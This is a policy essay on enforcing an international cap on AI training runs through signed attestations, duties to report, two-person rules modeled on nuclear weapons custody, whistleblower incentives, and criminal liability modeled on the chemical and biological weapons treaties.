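An employee usually knows more than an outside assessor. METR's team had to learn how Anthropic works from internal data and about fifteen interviews, while an engineer there already knows which jobs are normal. But outsiders can compare companies. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so it may notice if one developer's records are unusually thin.

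Outside assessors are more independent than employees, but they need the developer's goodwill as long as access is voluntary. A law that guaranteed access would largely remove that dependence, whereas an employee with a legal duty to report would still answer to a manager at the company.

Developers can also exclude outsiders much more easily than they can exclude employees. OpenAI can reject a Transluce assessor before the pilot starts, and Anthropic cancelled a check without dismissing anyone. A developer could also keep its own compliance officer away from a forbidden run, but some of the engineers who carry it out have to know about it, so a duty to report would be hardest to evade if it applied to them.

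An agreement could combine personal attestations with outside assessors by requiring engineers to answer an assessor's questions truthfully and making it a crime to lie. The engineers have the knowledge but lack independence, which the assessor would provide. At OpenAI, the rule on conversations works against this, because Apollo's report leaves out what an engineer tells Apollo unless the company confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

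## Two-person rules and personnel screening in nuclear weapons custody

Attestations and duties to report work mainly because people fear being punished for breaking the rules or hiding a violation. The US military also tries to make the worst violations physically difficult through a two-person rule, under which no one is ever left alone with a nuclear weapon. It screens everyone who works near one and requires them to report concerns about their colleagues. Some AI developers now use a version of the two-person rule to protect their models from theft.

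### Two people at the weapon

Under the two-person rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), at least two authorized people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task, so a guard who does not know how a technician should open a warhead cannot serve as the second person.

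The U.S. Air Force (2020) also requires each team member to have passed the military's reliability screening and completed nuclear safety training. Two people who both have only interim clearance from the screening may not form a team. Anyone who sees a wrong act must immediately try to stop it and must report it to a supervisor.

Personnel must also report any case in which someone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon alone, even if nothing suggests they did. An opportunity is much easier to notice and prove than sabotage. An AI developer could require engineers to report any gap that would let one person start a large training run alone.

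Failing to report such a case can be a crime for service members, though not for facility security officers. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction the Air Force has since replaced, warned service members that ignoring these duties violated Article 92 of the military's criminal code, which covers disobeying orders and regulations.

### Locks, seals and codes

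The Air Force uses the term "no-lone zone" for an area where nobody may be alone. It marks the zones at their internal entrances but forbids outside signs that would show intruders where to look. One approved way to store sensitive weapon components is in a vault inside such a zone, with two padlocks on every entrance that no one person can open alone. Motion and door detectors report to a staffed post elsewhere.

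Seals show whether someone has entered. During some maintenance at missile launch centers, a team closes a door with a numbered wire seal and confirms the number with someone at another site when applying the seal and when breaking it. The team receives its seals each day and may not store spares on site, which makes it hard to open the door and replace the seal undetected.

Many warheads contain a permissive action link, a device that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Intercontinental missiles also need coded inputs before launch. In missile silos, two people must turn launch keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

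These devices matter because a written rule works only if people obey it. If two airmen each know only half of a combination, neither can get in alone, even if willing to break the rule.

### Screening the people

Two unreliable people could still do great damage together. Since the early 1960s the military has therefore run the Personnel Reliability Program, which decides who may work with nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) describes how it works:

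1. **Screening.** A certifying official, who acts for the commander, reviews the candidate's background investigation and personnel file and interviews the candidate. Medical staff check health records, and the candidate takes drug tests.
2. **Continuous evaluation.** The official watches members' behavior at work and may look at police, medical and credit records. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.
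3. **Reporting.** Members must report anything about themselves or other members that might affect reliability, such as heavy drinking or debts.
4. **Removal.** The official can suspend a member for up to three months at a time and a year in total, or decertify the member, which goes on the member's permanent record. A senior official reviews each decertification.

Suspension lets someone going through a divorce step aside for a few weeks without permanently losing the job. Decertification is not formally a punishment either. These terms should make people more willing to report themselves, though a permanent record may still frighten them. An AI agreement could offer similar terms to a signer who has doubts, for example by letting a colleague sign instead while an inspector investigates.

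About 66,500 people were in the program in 1990, including 1,800 civilians, according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992). For several years, the military had permanently removed less than 4 percent of members annually, or fewer than 2,700 people at 1990 enrollment, for reasons including drug abuse, negligence, serious crimes and poor health. The services must still report enrollment and removals to the Pentagon every year, but recent totals do not appear to be public.

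Removal figures can mislead because people leave such programs for many reasons. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* covers removals from 1992 through 2000 in a parallel program run by the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads. Most removals were for administrative reasons, such as retirement or late paperwork. Generally less than 5 percent of each year's removals followed conduct that raised doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability.

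Reporting by colleagues was the weak part of the military program. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems this way, and the directive then in force did not require colleagues to report them. GAO described two Navy cases. In one, a guard who had talked to fellow servicemen about suicide killed himself on duty. They had not reported his remarks because he was always "joking around". In the other, colleagues knew that a man carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and talked about having no problem killing anyone. Supervisors never heard about this, and he killed three people and then himself.

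The Pentagon responded by drafting an explicit duty to report colleagues. Under the draft, anyone who kept quiet might cast doubt on their own reliability and could lose their post as a result.

### Minot, 2007

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which was to take them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. The six missiles under one wing carried nuclear warheads, though none of the twelve should have.

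Several checks should have caught the mistake:

- Handlers in the storage bunker were supposed to inspect every missile, but did not.
- The crew that towed the missiles began hooking them up before the inspection was over.
- The control center that tracked munitions did not properly check their status in its records.
- The bomber's radar navigator looked only at the missiles on the side without warheads.

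The bomber sat at Minot overnight without the guards required for nuclear weapons, and flew to Louisiana the next day. It sat there for hours before a ground crew noticed the six nuclear warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

The Air Force relieved several commanders and decertified 65 airmen under the reliability program. The following June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates obtained the resignations of the Air Force's civilian and military heads after another inquiry, this one into a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan.

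The two-person rule requires each person to detect a wrong step, and this part of the rule failed at Minot. Many people handled the missiles, and the checks could fail even if all of them were loyal. A second person adds little if both assume that somebody else has already checked. The zones and guards failed because they protect only what people know to be a nuclear weapon. Similarly, a rule at an AI developer that requires two approvals for any run above 10²⁵ operations doesn't protect against a large run that someone has labeled a small test.

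### Malmstrom, 2014

In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their proficiency tests by phone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) reports that the base had roughly 190 launch officers and that the Air Force's chief of staff knew of no larger cheating case in the missile force.

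The Air Force implicated 100 officers in all and cleared nine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its investigation substantiated misconduct by 79, a figure that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) also gives. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks it down:

| What the officers did | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent and received test answers | 28 |
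| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received test information | 30 |
| Asked for information but did not get it | 3 |
| Knew of the cheating and did not report it | 5 |

A drug investigation, not a colleague's report, exposed the cheating. Investigators found test material on officers' phones, according to Harper (2014), in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*. The Air Force acknowledged in its report that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

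The duty to report colleagues failed in this case, probably because 74 of the 79 officers in the table had cheated or tried to, and could not report the others without exposing themselves. HealthSouth's executives were in the same position. A duty to report works best when people learn of a violation before they take part in it.

The investigation concluded that no commander knew of the specific cheating, but that leaders had pressed young officers for high scores and tacitly condoned rule-bending, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The Air Force fired nine commanders and let the colonel in charge of the missile wing resign. An AI company that rewards managers for clean quarterly certificates could create the same pressure.

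The cheating also weakened the two-person rule, although there is no sign that anyone tampered with a missile. The Air Force relies partly on tests to know that an officer would recognize a wrong procedure. Launch officers work in pairs, and if Malmstrom had paired its 190 officers at random, about one pair in six would have consisted of two of the 79. Officers who were already hiding the cheating for each other may have found it easier to keep other secrets.

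### When both people have the same order

The two-person rule stops one person from acting against orders, but it does not stop two people who have both been ordered to break the rules, and the military does not intend it to. The Department of Defense aims to prevent the deliberate launch of nuclear weapons except under war orders or "when directed by competent authority". If a valid order arrives, two launch officers are supposed to carry it out together.

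Dumas (2001) argues more broadly that moving responsibility for nuclear forces from individuals to groups does not by itself protect against error, illness or malevolence. This is right, but a second person still helps a great deal against one disturbed or bribed individual. A limit on AI training faces a different threat, because the order to break it may come from the top of the company or from the government. If the chief executive orders two engineers to start a forbidden run, the second engineer does not prevent the run and only reduces the chance of a mistake in starting it.

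### Access to model weights

AI developers adopted two-party controls mainly to stop theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the RAND research institute, defines five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. The threats it covers include bribery and extortion of employees. Among other measures, it recommends that developers keep the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and run programs to detect insider threats.

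Two-party authorization fits this approach because a thief who has bribed one engineer still needs another. Typically, an engineer who needs the weights submits a request with a reason, a colleague approves it, and the system grants access for a limited time and logs what happens. In 2024, OpenAI described such a system, in which several people must approve access to storage that holds weights.

In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among the more than 100 security controls it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, so that stealing them would take longer and monitors would have more time to notice. But the security standard behind these controls did not cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process weights. California's SB 53 requires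 large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it does not require two-party authorization.

These controls are weaker than the nuclear rule in one respect, because the second engineer may see only a written request and has to trust the requester to follow it, whereas the second airman watches the work. Software makes this worse because changing a few lines can alter what a job does. The Department of Defense has updated its nuclear safety standards to account for digital threats.

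The volume of requests is another problem. Dumas lists boredom and routine among the causes of serious failures in nuclear forces, and an engineer who approves forty requests a day will probably stop reading them. If AI agents file most of the requests, there could be thousands. A two-person rule is easier to apply to a training cap than to theft, since only a few runs come near 10²⁶ operations and two people could examine each one closely.

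### A second person from another authority

To enforce a treaty, the second person would have to answer to someone other than the developer. The authority would appoint and pay this keyholder, and the developer could not dismiss them. A large run might then proceed like this:

1. The developer declares the run's size, purpose and chips.
2. The keyholder compares the declaration with the job's actual settings.
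3. Both enter a digital key, without which the scheduling software will not start the job.
4. The software stops the job at the approved number of operations, and continuing requires both keys again.

Just as the second airman must be able to recognize an incorrect step, the keyholder would need to understand training code well enough to recognize a false setting. They would also need to see smaller jobs, or the developer could split one forbidden run into ten permitted ones. Whoever maintains the scheduling software could remove the check, so changes to that software should also require both keys. These measures would not reveal a run on an undeclared cluster.

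Which violations a keyholder can stop depends on the authority the keyholder represents. A keyholder from the developer's own government could block a company that was cheating on its own, but would probably approve a run the government had ordered. Only a keyholder from an international body or the rival state would be an obstacle to both.

American nuclear weapons in Europe provide a partial precedent. US troops keep custody of weapons that some NATO allies would deliver with their own aircraft, and hand one over only after a valid order arrives through both the American and NATO chains of command. The US Air Force also lets foreign nationals serve on two-person teams at allied bases if their country runs an equivalent reliability program. People who answer to different governments can therefore share control of the most sensitive equipment, although these governments are allies and the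 United States alone keeps custody until the order comes.

A rival's keyholder could abuse the position by refusing permitted runs to slow the developer down. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 idle chips would cost $960,000 a day. The treaty could limit refusals to listed reasons, such as a declared size that does not match the settings, and require a decision on appeal within a day or two. Alternatively, it could give the keyholder advance notice of every large run and the right to report it, but no veto. A developer would accept that more readily, but could then finish a forbidden run while the governments argued about the report.

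## Whether more signers make silence harder to keep

A two-person rule offers little protection if both people have the same reason to keep quiet. Attestations can involve more than two people. Scher's proposal asks for statements from perhaps five or more employees, and a large developer could easily supply ten. How much the extra signatures help depends on why people stay silent.

Suppose a developer has broken the cap on training, and several employees who know about it must sign a statement that it has not. Each has a probability p of refusing to sign or telling the authorities. If n signers decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 percent, that chance is 23 percent for five signers, 40 percent for ten and 87 percent for forty.

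The formula stops working if the signers' decisions depend on something they share. Suppose loyalty or fear keeps everybody quiet in nine out of ten companies, while in the tenth each signer has a one-half chance of speaking. The average signer still speaks 5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten speaks falls from 40 percent to about 10 percent, and a hundred signers would not raise it above 10 percent. Milder pressure lowers the chance less. If each signer's chance of speaking is 1 percent in half of the companies and 9 percent in the other half, at least one of ten still speaks 35 percent of the time.

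Employees of an AI developer often have the same friends, and many own stock in the company, so they gain from a better model. Kingsuwankul (2025), in *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?*, tested the effect of shared stakes on 712 people in Lyon. In the main part of the experiment, groups of three watched a video of a die roll, chatted online for five minutes, and then each reported the number. Higher numbers generally paid more, and without an oath, more than 90 percent of people lied.

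A compulsory oath reduced lying by about 18 percentage points when each person's pay depended only on their own report. When people in groups of three were paid only if all three reported the same number, the oath reduced lying by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. Signers who own stock in the developer are closer to the second case, so an authority would do better to choose some signers whose pay does not depend on the model.

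### Waiting for somebody else

Even insiders who want the violation exposed may stay silent, because each hopes that a colleague will expose it. *Let George Do It* recounts how the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. If at least one person speaks, everyone gets a benefit b, but each person who speaks also loses c, which is smaller than b.

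A signer who speaks ends up with b − c. A signer who stays silent gets b for free unless all the others are silent too. Let q be the probability that any one signer stays silent. When everyone behaves alike, the game is in equilibrium if speaking and silence are equally attractive:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the probability that all n signers stay silent is qⁿ = (c/b)ⁿ⁄⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. If speaking costs half as much as exposure is worth, the results are:

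| Signers | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

In this model, adding signers makes silence more likely. A lone insider would speak, because nobody else will.

In experiments, larger groups do better than the model predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, had groups of different sizes play the game in a laboratory. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which contradicts the theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), other experiments also typically do not find that larger groups do worse. Goeree and colleagues explain their result by random variation in people's choices, which makes it likely that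 somebody in a large group will volunteer even when doing so is slightly against their own interest.

A 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané is less encouraging. Students overheard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before it ended, 85 percent of those who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could. If five people each independently had a 31 percent chance of going for help, at least one would go 84 percent of the time, so on these figures four extra witnesses don't make help more likely.

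Neither experiment involved a boss. Random differences between people helped the larger groups in the laboratory, but a threat from the chief executive affects every signer at once. I therefore expect large groups of signers to do somewhat worse than the laboratory groups.

The volunteer's dilemma also has equilibria in which one particular person speaks and the others rely on that person to do so. An embedded compliance officer could fill this role, since everyone knows that reporting is the officer's job. But the others then have less reason to speak, which is dangerous if the company hides the run from the officer.

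### When silence carries a penalty

Many signers would gain nothing from exposing a violation. They may think the run was harmless, or want to keep their jobs. The law has to penalize these signers for staying silent.

Say that speaking costs a signer 10 months' salary in lost career prospects, and that anyone whose silence comes to light pays a penalty F worth 40 months' salary. Let d be the chance that inspectors find the run without help from any signer. If all the signers are silent, each faces an expected penalty of dF:

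- With d at 0.1, silence costs 4 months' salary and speaking costs 10. Nobody wants to speak first.
- With d at 0.3, silence costs 12. Each signer prefers to speak, whatever the others do.

Joint silence is therefore stable when dF is smaller than c, which here means when d is below 0.25. But even when d is 0.1, a signer who knows that a colleague is about to talk would lose 40 by staying silent and only 10 by speaking, and so would rather speak. The same people under the same law could all stay silent or all speak, depending on what they expect each other to do.

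With d at 0.1, a signer has reason to speak if they think there is more than about a one in six chance that somebody else will. If signers decide independently, that takes only a 2 percent chance for each of the other nine in a group of ten, or half a percent for each of the others in a group of forty. This reverses the effect of numbers in the volunteer's dilemma, because here a colleague who speaks harms those who stay silent instead of helping them.

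The company will try to convince signers that nobody will talk. It could have them sign in the same meeting, where each sees the others sign. Kingsuwankul's experiment suggests that discussion matters too. Among people who had taken a compulsory oath and were paid separately, groups whose members had chatted were about 50 percentage points more likely to all tell the same lie than sets of people who had not chatted. An authority can make signers submit their statements separately, but it can't stop them from talking to each other.

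The authority could also accept sealed reports and open them only when a second one about the same run arrives. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that some American universities have used, works on a similar principle. Nobody has to come forward alone, but if only one person ever reports, the authority might never read the report. For a training run that ends within months, the authority should probably open a sealed report after a few weeks even if no second one has arrived.

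A larger penalty cannot make up for a low chance of discovery. If the chance of discovery, d, were only 1 percent, the penalty, F, would have to exceed 1,000 months' salary to break joint silence, and few courts would impose an equivalent sentence on a manager who had only noticed an electricity bill.

### After the first false signature

All these calculations assume that the signer has not lied yet. Once a manager has signed one false statement, reporting the run also means confessing to a crime. Reporting then costs 50 months' salary (10 for the career and 40 for the penalty), while silence costs 40 even if exposure is certain, so on these numbers the manager never reports the run.

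| | Cost of speaking | Silence, d = 0.1 | Silence, d = 0.3 | Silence, a colleague will speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a false signature | 10 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| After one, without immunity | 50 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| After one, with immunity | 10 | 4 | 12 | 40 |

Extra signers can backfire. Someone who noticed the run but had no part in it can report it without confessing to a crime. Once that person knowingly signs a false certificate, reporting the run also means admitting to the false signature. HealthSouth's executives and Malmstrom's launch officers were similarly trapped by their own involvement. The authority therefore has its best chance of learning about a violation on the first signing date after it begins. Later dates are much less useful unless signers have a safe way to correct what they signed.

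Immunity for corrections brings the loss from speaking back to 10. It does not guarantee that anyone will speak, because with d at 0.1 a signer still loses less by staying silent if nobody else is likely to talk. But it again gives a signer who begins to doubt the others a reason to speak first.

Partial leniency is much less effective. If a correction halves the penalty, a signer who speaks up still loses 30. That would persuade a signer who is sure that a colleague is about to confess, but not one who puts the chance of discovery at 30 percent and so faces an expected penalty of 12. The law would have to waive more than 95 percent of the penalty to persuade the second signer.

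Competition authorities commonly give full immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, proposes adapting this policy for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where inquiries have repeatedly found that hospitals ignored or punished staff who raised concerns. Ercole models what happens after someone makes a report, when managers decide whether to believe it and colleagues decide whether to support it. Colleagues who believe the report may say nothing because giving evidence would draw attention to their own conduct, and the managers then dismiss it.

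Protecting the original whistleblower from being fired does not change this calculation for the colleagues. In Ercole's model, such protection can increase the number of reports without increasing the number upheld. Legal liability for managers helps only in proportion to the chance that a wrongly dismissed report comes to light, just as F matters only through d. Ercole would give immunity to every colleague who voluntarily supports a report, not only the first.

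No data support the model, and corroboration from colleagues may matter less at an AI developer than in a hospital, because an inspector could check a report against logs and electricity bills. But a prosecutor will usually want a second witness. The obvious compromise is to give full immunity to the first signer who corrects a statement and a large reduction in penalty to those who then confirm the correction. Full immunity for all would weaken the incentive to confess first, because a signer could safely wait for somebody else to do it.

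Ercole also distinguishes colleagues who stay silent from those who write complaints to discredit the whistleblower. The complaints leave a record with names on it, so a high enough chance of exposure can make writing them irrational. Passive silence is harder to deter. A required signature turns some of that silence into a documented act, which is a good argument for attestations as long as the signer can still correct the document.

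An executive who expects immunity might sign a false certificate, finish the model, and correct the certificate when inspectors get close. American perjury law addresses a similar problem by limiting the defense of recantation. Under one federal statute, witnesses who admit a lie in the same court or grand jury proceeding can escape prosecution, but most courts require them to do so before the lie has done much damage and before it is about to be exposed. The general perjury and false statement offenses, which would cover most attestations, have no such defense.

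An AI law could offer immunity to people who admit to a false signature before an inspector asks about the run, but not to whoever ordered the run. The signer should also have to hand over evidence. The manager who approved the electricity bill could then come forward, while the chief executive would still face charges for breaking the cap.

### What speaking costs

Immunity removes the penalty for having lied, but it doesn't protect a signer's career after speaking up. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from two lists of well-known cases, dating from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent. The ranges reflect cases with missing information. Four of the 30 received death threats.

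At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases. That figure may understate how well rewards work, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Still, the findings suggest that comparing c with dF leaves out much of what motivates the people who speak up.

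The sample consists of famous whistleblowers who were eventually heard, so it cannot show how likely an ordinary insider is to speak. It is also weak evidence on the false-signature trap. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers were complicit in the wrongdoing, so some people come forward despite their own involvement, but nobody knows how many others in their position kept quiet.

The timing of reports is a problem for a cap on training, because a run at the cap could be over in five months. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and half of all first reports went to somebody inside the organization. A quarterly signature would force a decision sooner, which may matter more than any effect on how many people eventually speak.

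Fraud cases give a better idea of how often employees are the ones who reveal wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19 percent of them, more than industry regulators (16 percent), auditors (14 percent), the media (14 percent) or the SEC (6 percent). In about four cases out of five, someone else exposed the fraud, though employees presumably knew about most of them. The data exclude frauds that never came out.

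Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, people and organizations with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered 35 percent of the cases studied. Afterward, they discovered slightly over half. A legal duty to report may therefore help, but the Act changed too many things at once to be sure.

In a later version of the study, Dyck and colleagues concluded that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing", according to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010). The exception was employees who could sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, as the former NetCracker employee did. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI whistleblowers, who may be giving up very well-paid careers, unless the penalties are large enough. Under the state AI laws, 30 percent of the maximum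 fine for a first violation would be $300,000, which is probably too little to tempt a senior researcher at a frontier developer.

### Whether signing makes people more honest

A signature might also raise p directly, by making people less willing to lie. Studies of executive certification could not isolate this effect, but experiments can test for it because the experimenter decides who signs.

The best-known result in this field was wrong. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. Governments put effort into applying the idea. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, including all five of the original researchers, ran six studies with 5,794 people and found no such effect.

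The 2012 paper also included a field experiment in which 13,488 car insurance customers reported their mileage. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates flawed research, showed that someone had fabricated the data. Just as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 1,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. People normally round their mileage, but these figures were not rounded. Data Colada could not tell from the data who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper that year.

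This leaves open whether signing is better than not signing, which Kristal and colleagues expressly did not try to settle. The largest test so far is *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024). In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in an online task and then reported their income for a tax that went to charity. Some took no oath, and the rest took one of 21 versions.

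Ten of the oaths clearly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Without an oath, 31 percent of people under-reported their income. That fell to 18.5 percent with the most effective oath, in which people promised to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Oaths that appealed to the person's character or to the trust of fellow citizens did little.

Naming the exact act in an attestation, such as a training run above 10²⁶ operations, is sensible for legal reasons, but the experiment only weakly supports it. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the specialized oaths was reliably better than a plain promise to be honest.

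Other trials are less favorable. *Commitment Requests Do Not Affect Truth-Telling in Laboratory and Online Experiments* (2023) found that asking people to sign a no-cheating declaration had no effect on truth-telling, whether the declaration mentioned ethics or possible sanctions. In Kingsuwankul's experiment, a voluntary oath reduced lying by almost 20 percentage points more than a compulsory one, even counting those who declined to take it. An attestation is compulsory by design, although a protected right to refuse would give signers some of the freedom that a voluntary oath allows.

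All of these people were lying for small sums, with no employer pressing them to. The results suggest that a signature has a modest effect on conscience, which would still be useful if signers decided independently. If p, each signer's chance of speaking, rose from 5 to 8 percent, the chance that at least one of ten speaks would rise from 40 to 57 percent. The gain would be much smaller if the signers were under strong shared pressure.

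Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, found that oaths greatly increased truth-telling, and that people who still broke their promise gave ambiguous answers rather than blatant lies. An AI executive with a guilty conscience would probably also answer ambiguously if the certificate allowed it. A certificate that asks for the size of the largest training run as a number leaves very little room for ambiguity.

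## Criminal liability under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

An agreement to cap AI training would bind the states that joined it, but an engineer who helped to break the cap would not automatically commit a crime. Treaties usually set no punishment for individuals. People become liable when their own legislature makes the banned conduct a crime, through what lawyers call implementing legislation. States have passed such laws for the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each of which bans a whole class of weapons.

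### From the treaty to the individual

*Article VII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and to pass "penal legislation" to that effect. The state must also extend those penal laws to its nationals when they act abroad. This second duty covers only individuals, so a state can comply while leaving its companies free to act through a foreign branch.

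Article VII also leaves the severity of the punishment to each state. According to an OPCW paper, the sanctions may be criminal or merely administrative. One member could therefore impose life imprisonment for an act that another punishes with a fine. An AI agreement with the same wording would let a government formally comply with penalties too small to deter a developer.

The biological treaty is vaguer. Its Article IV requires each state to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of the weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, as quoted in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The article does not mention criminal law or nationals abroad.

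The United States ratified the biological treaty in 1975 but did not make developing biological weapons a specific crime until 1990. During those fifteen years the treaty bound the American government, but prosecutors could charge an individual American who built such a weapon only under some other law. Britain passed its statute in 1974, before it ratified the treaty. A fifteen-year delay would be far too long for an agreement on AI, since a training run at the cap takes about five months.

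### What the American and British laws forbid

In the United States, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* made chemical weapons a crime under Section 229 of Title 18. Section 175, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, implements the Biological Weapons Convention. The British laws are the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* and the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*.

| Law | Main conduct | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Reach abroad |
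|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 229 (chemical) | Developing, producing, acquiring, transferring, possessing, using or threatening to use a weapon, or helping someone to | Knowing | Any term of years; death if someone dies | Acts by or against US nationals, or against US government property |
| US, section 175 (biological) | Developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or possessing an agent for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state to | Knowing | Life | Acts by or against US nationals |
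| UK, 1996 Act (chemical) | Using, developing, producing, possessing or transferring a weapon, or making military preparations to use one | Depends on the intended use; for some conduct, the accused can prove ignorance | Life | UK nationals and companies |
| UK, 1974 Act (biological) | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, retaining or transferring an agent with no peaceful justification | Not stated, except for transfers, where the person must know or have reason to believe that the purpose is not peaceful | Life | UK persons, since December 2001 |

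Most of these offenses depend on purpose. Factories legally use phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, to make plastics, but the same tank becomes a chemical weapon if its owner intends to attack someone with it. Prosecutors often have to infer that intent from the quantity and the circumstances. A cap on training would avoid this difficulty because it would apply regardless of the developer's purpose.

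Section 2 of the 1996 Act gives people who come across a weapon a reason to report it. Someone accused of using, possessing or transferring a weapon has a defense if they informed the authorities as soon as reasonably practicable after first suspecting what it was. The defense does not cover developing or producing a weapon. Immunity for people who correct a false AI attestation could work the same way.

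The Act is also stricter on executives than most of the laws that AI proposals use as models. When a company commits an offense under the Act, a director or manager who consented to it, connived at it, or let it happen through neglect is also guilty. A director who failed through neglect to ask what the new building was for could face the same life sentence as one who approved the plans. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company had committed the offense, and they need the Attorney General's consent to bring charges over the weapon.

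### False and missing declarations

A chemical weapons program needs factories and ingredients, many of which also have civilian uses. The treaty therefore requires states to declare certain chemical activities, and states get most of the information from companies. For a British manufacturer, the process works like this:

1. A government office called the National Authority asks the company what it made, used, imported or exported in the past year, and what it expects to make or use in the next.
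2. The company enters the figures in a secure database.
3. The National Authority compiles the answers from all companies and sends the national declaration to the OPCW.
4. The OPCW chooses some declared sites and sends inspectors, who may take samples, to check whether the activities match.

An AI agreement could use the same chain, with training runs in place of chemicals. The forecasts are especially relevant because Scher's proposed attestation also covers research that a developer has only planned.

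Britain's authority collects information from about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The OPCW inspected five British sites in 2025. Two were at the government's defense laboratory, and the other three made ordinary organic chemicals, a category in which 66 organizations filed declarations. If the OPCW chose at random, a company that filed a false declaration in that category would have had roughly a one in 22 chance of being inspected that year, and the inspectors might still have missed the false information.

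Both countries punish people who withhold information from the authorities, even if nobody finds a weapon. *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, published on govinfo, sets out the American penalties for failing to file reports, and the current regulation, eCFR's *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings*, repeats them.

| Conduct | United Kingdom | United States |
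|---|---|---|
| Withholding required information | A fine | Up to one year in prison, or a civil penalty of up to $5,000 |
| Knowingly giving false information | Up to two years in prison | Up to five years under the general false-statement law |
| Obstructing an inspection | A fine | Up to one year in prison, or a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day |

These offenses are the closest thing to a personal attestation under either treaty. The British minister can demand information from "any person", in whatever form the notice specifies, so the minister could apparently ask a named plant manager for a signed statement. But the Act does not require one, and an organization usually answers.

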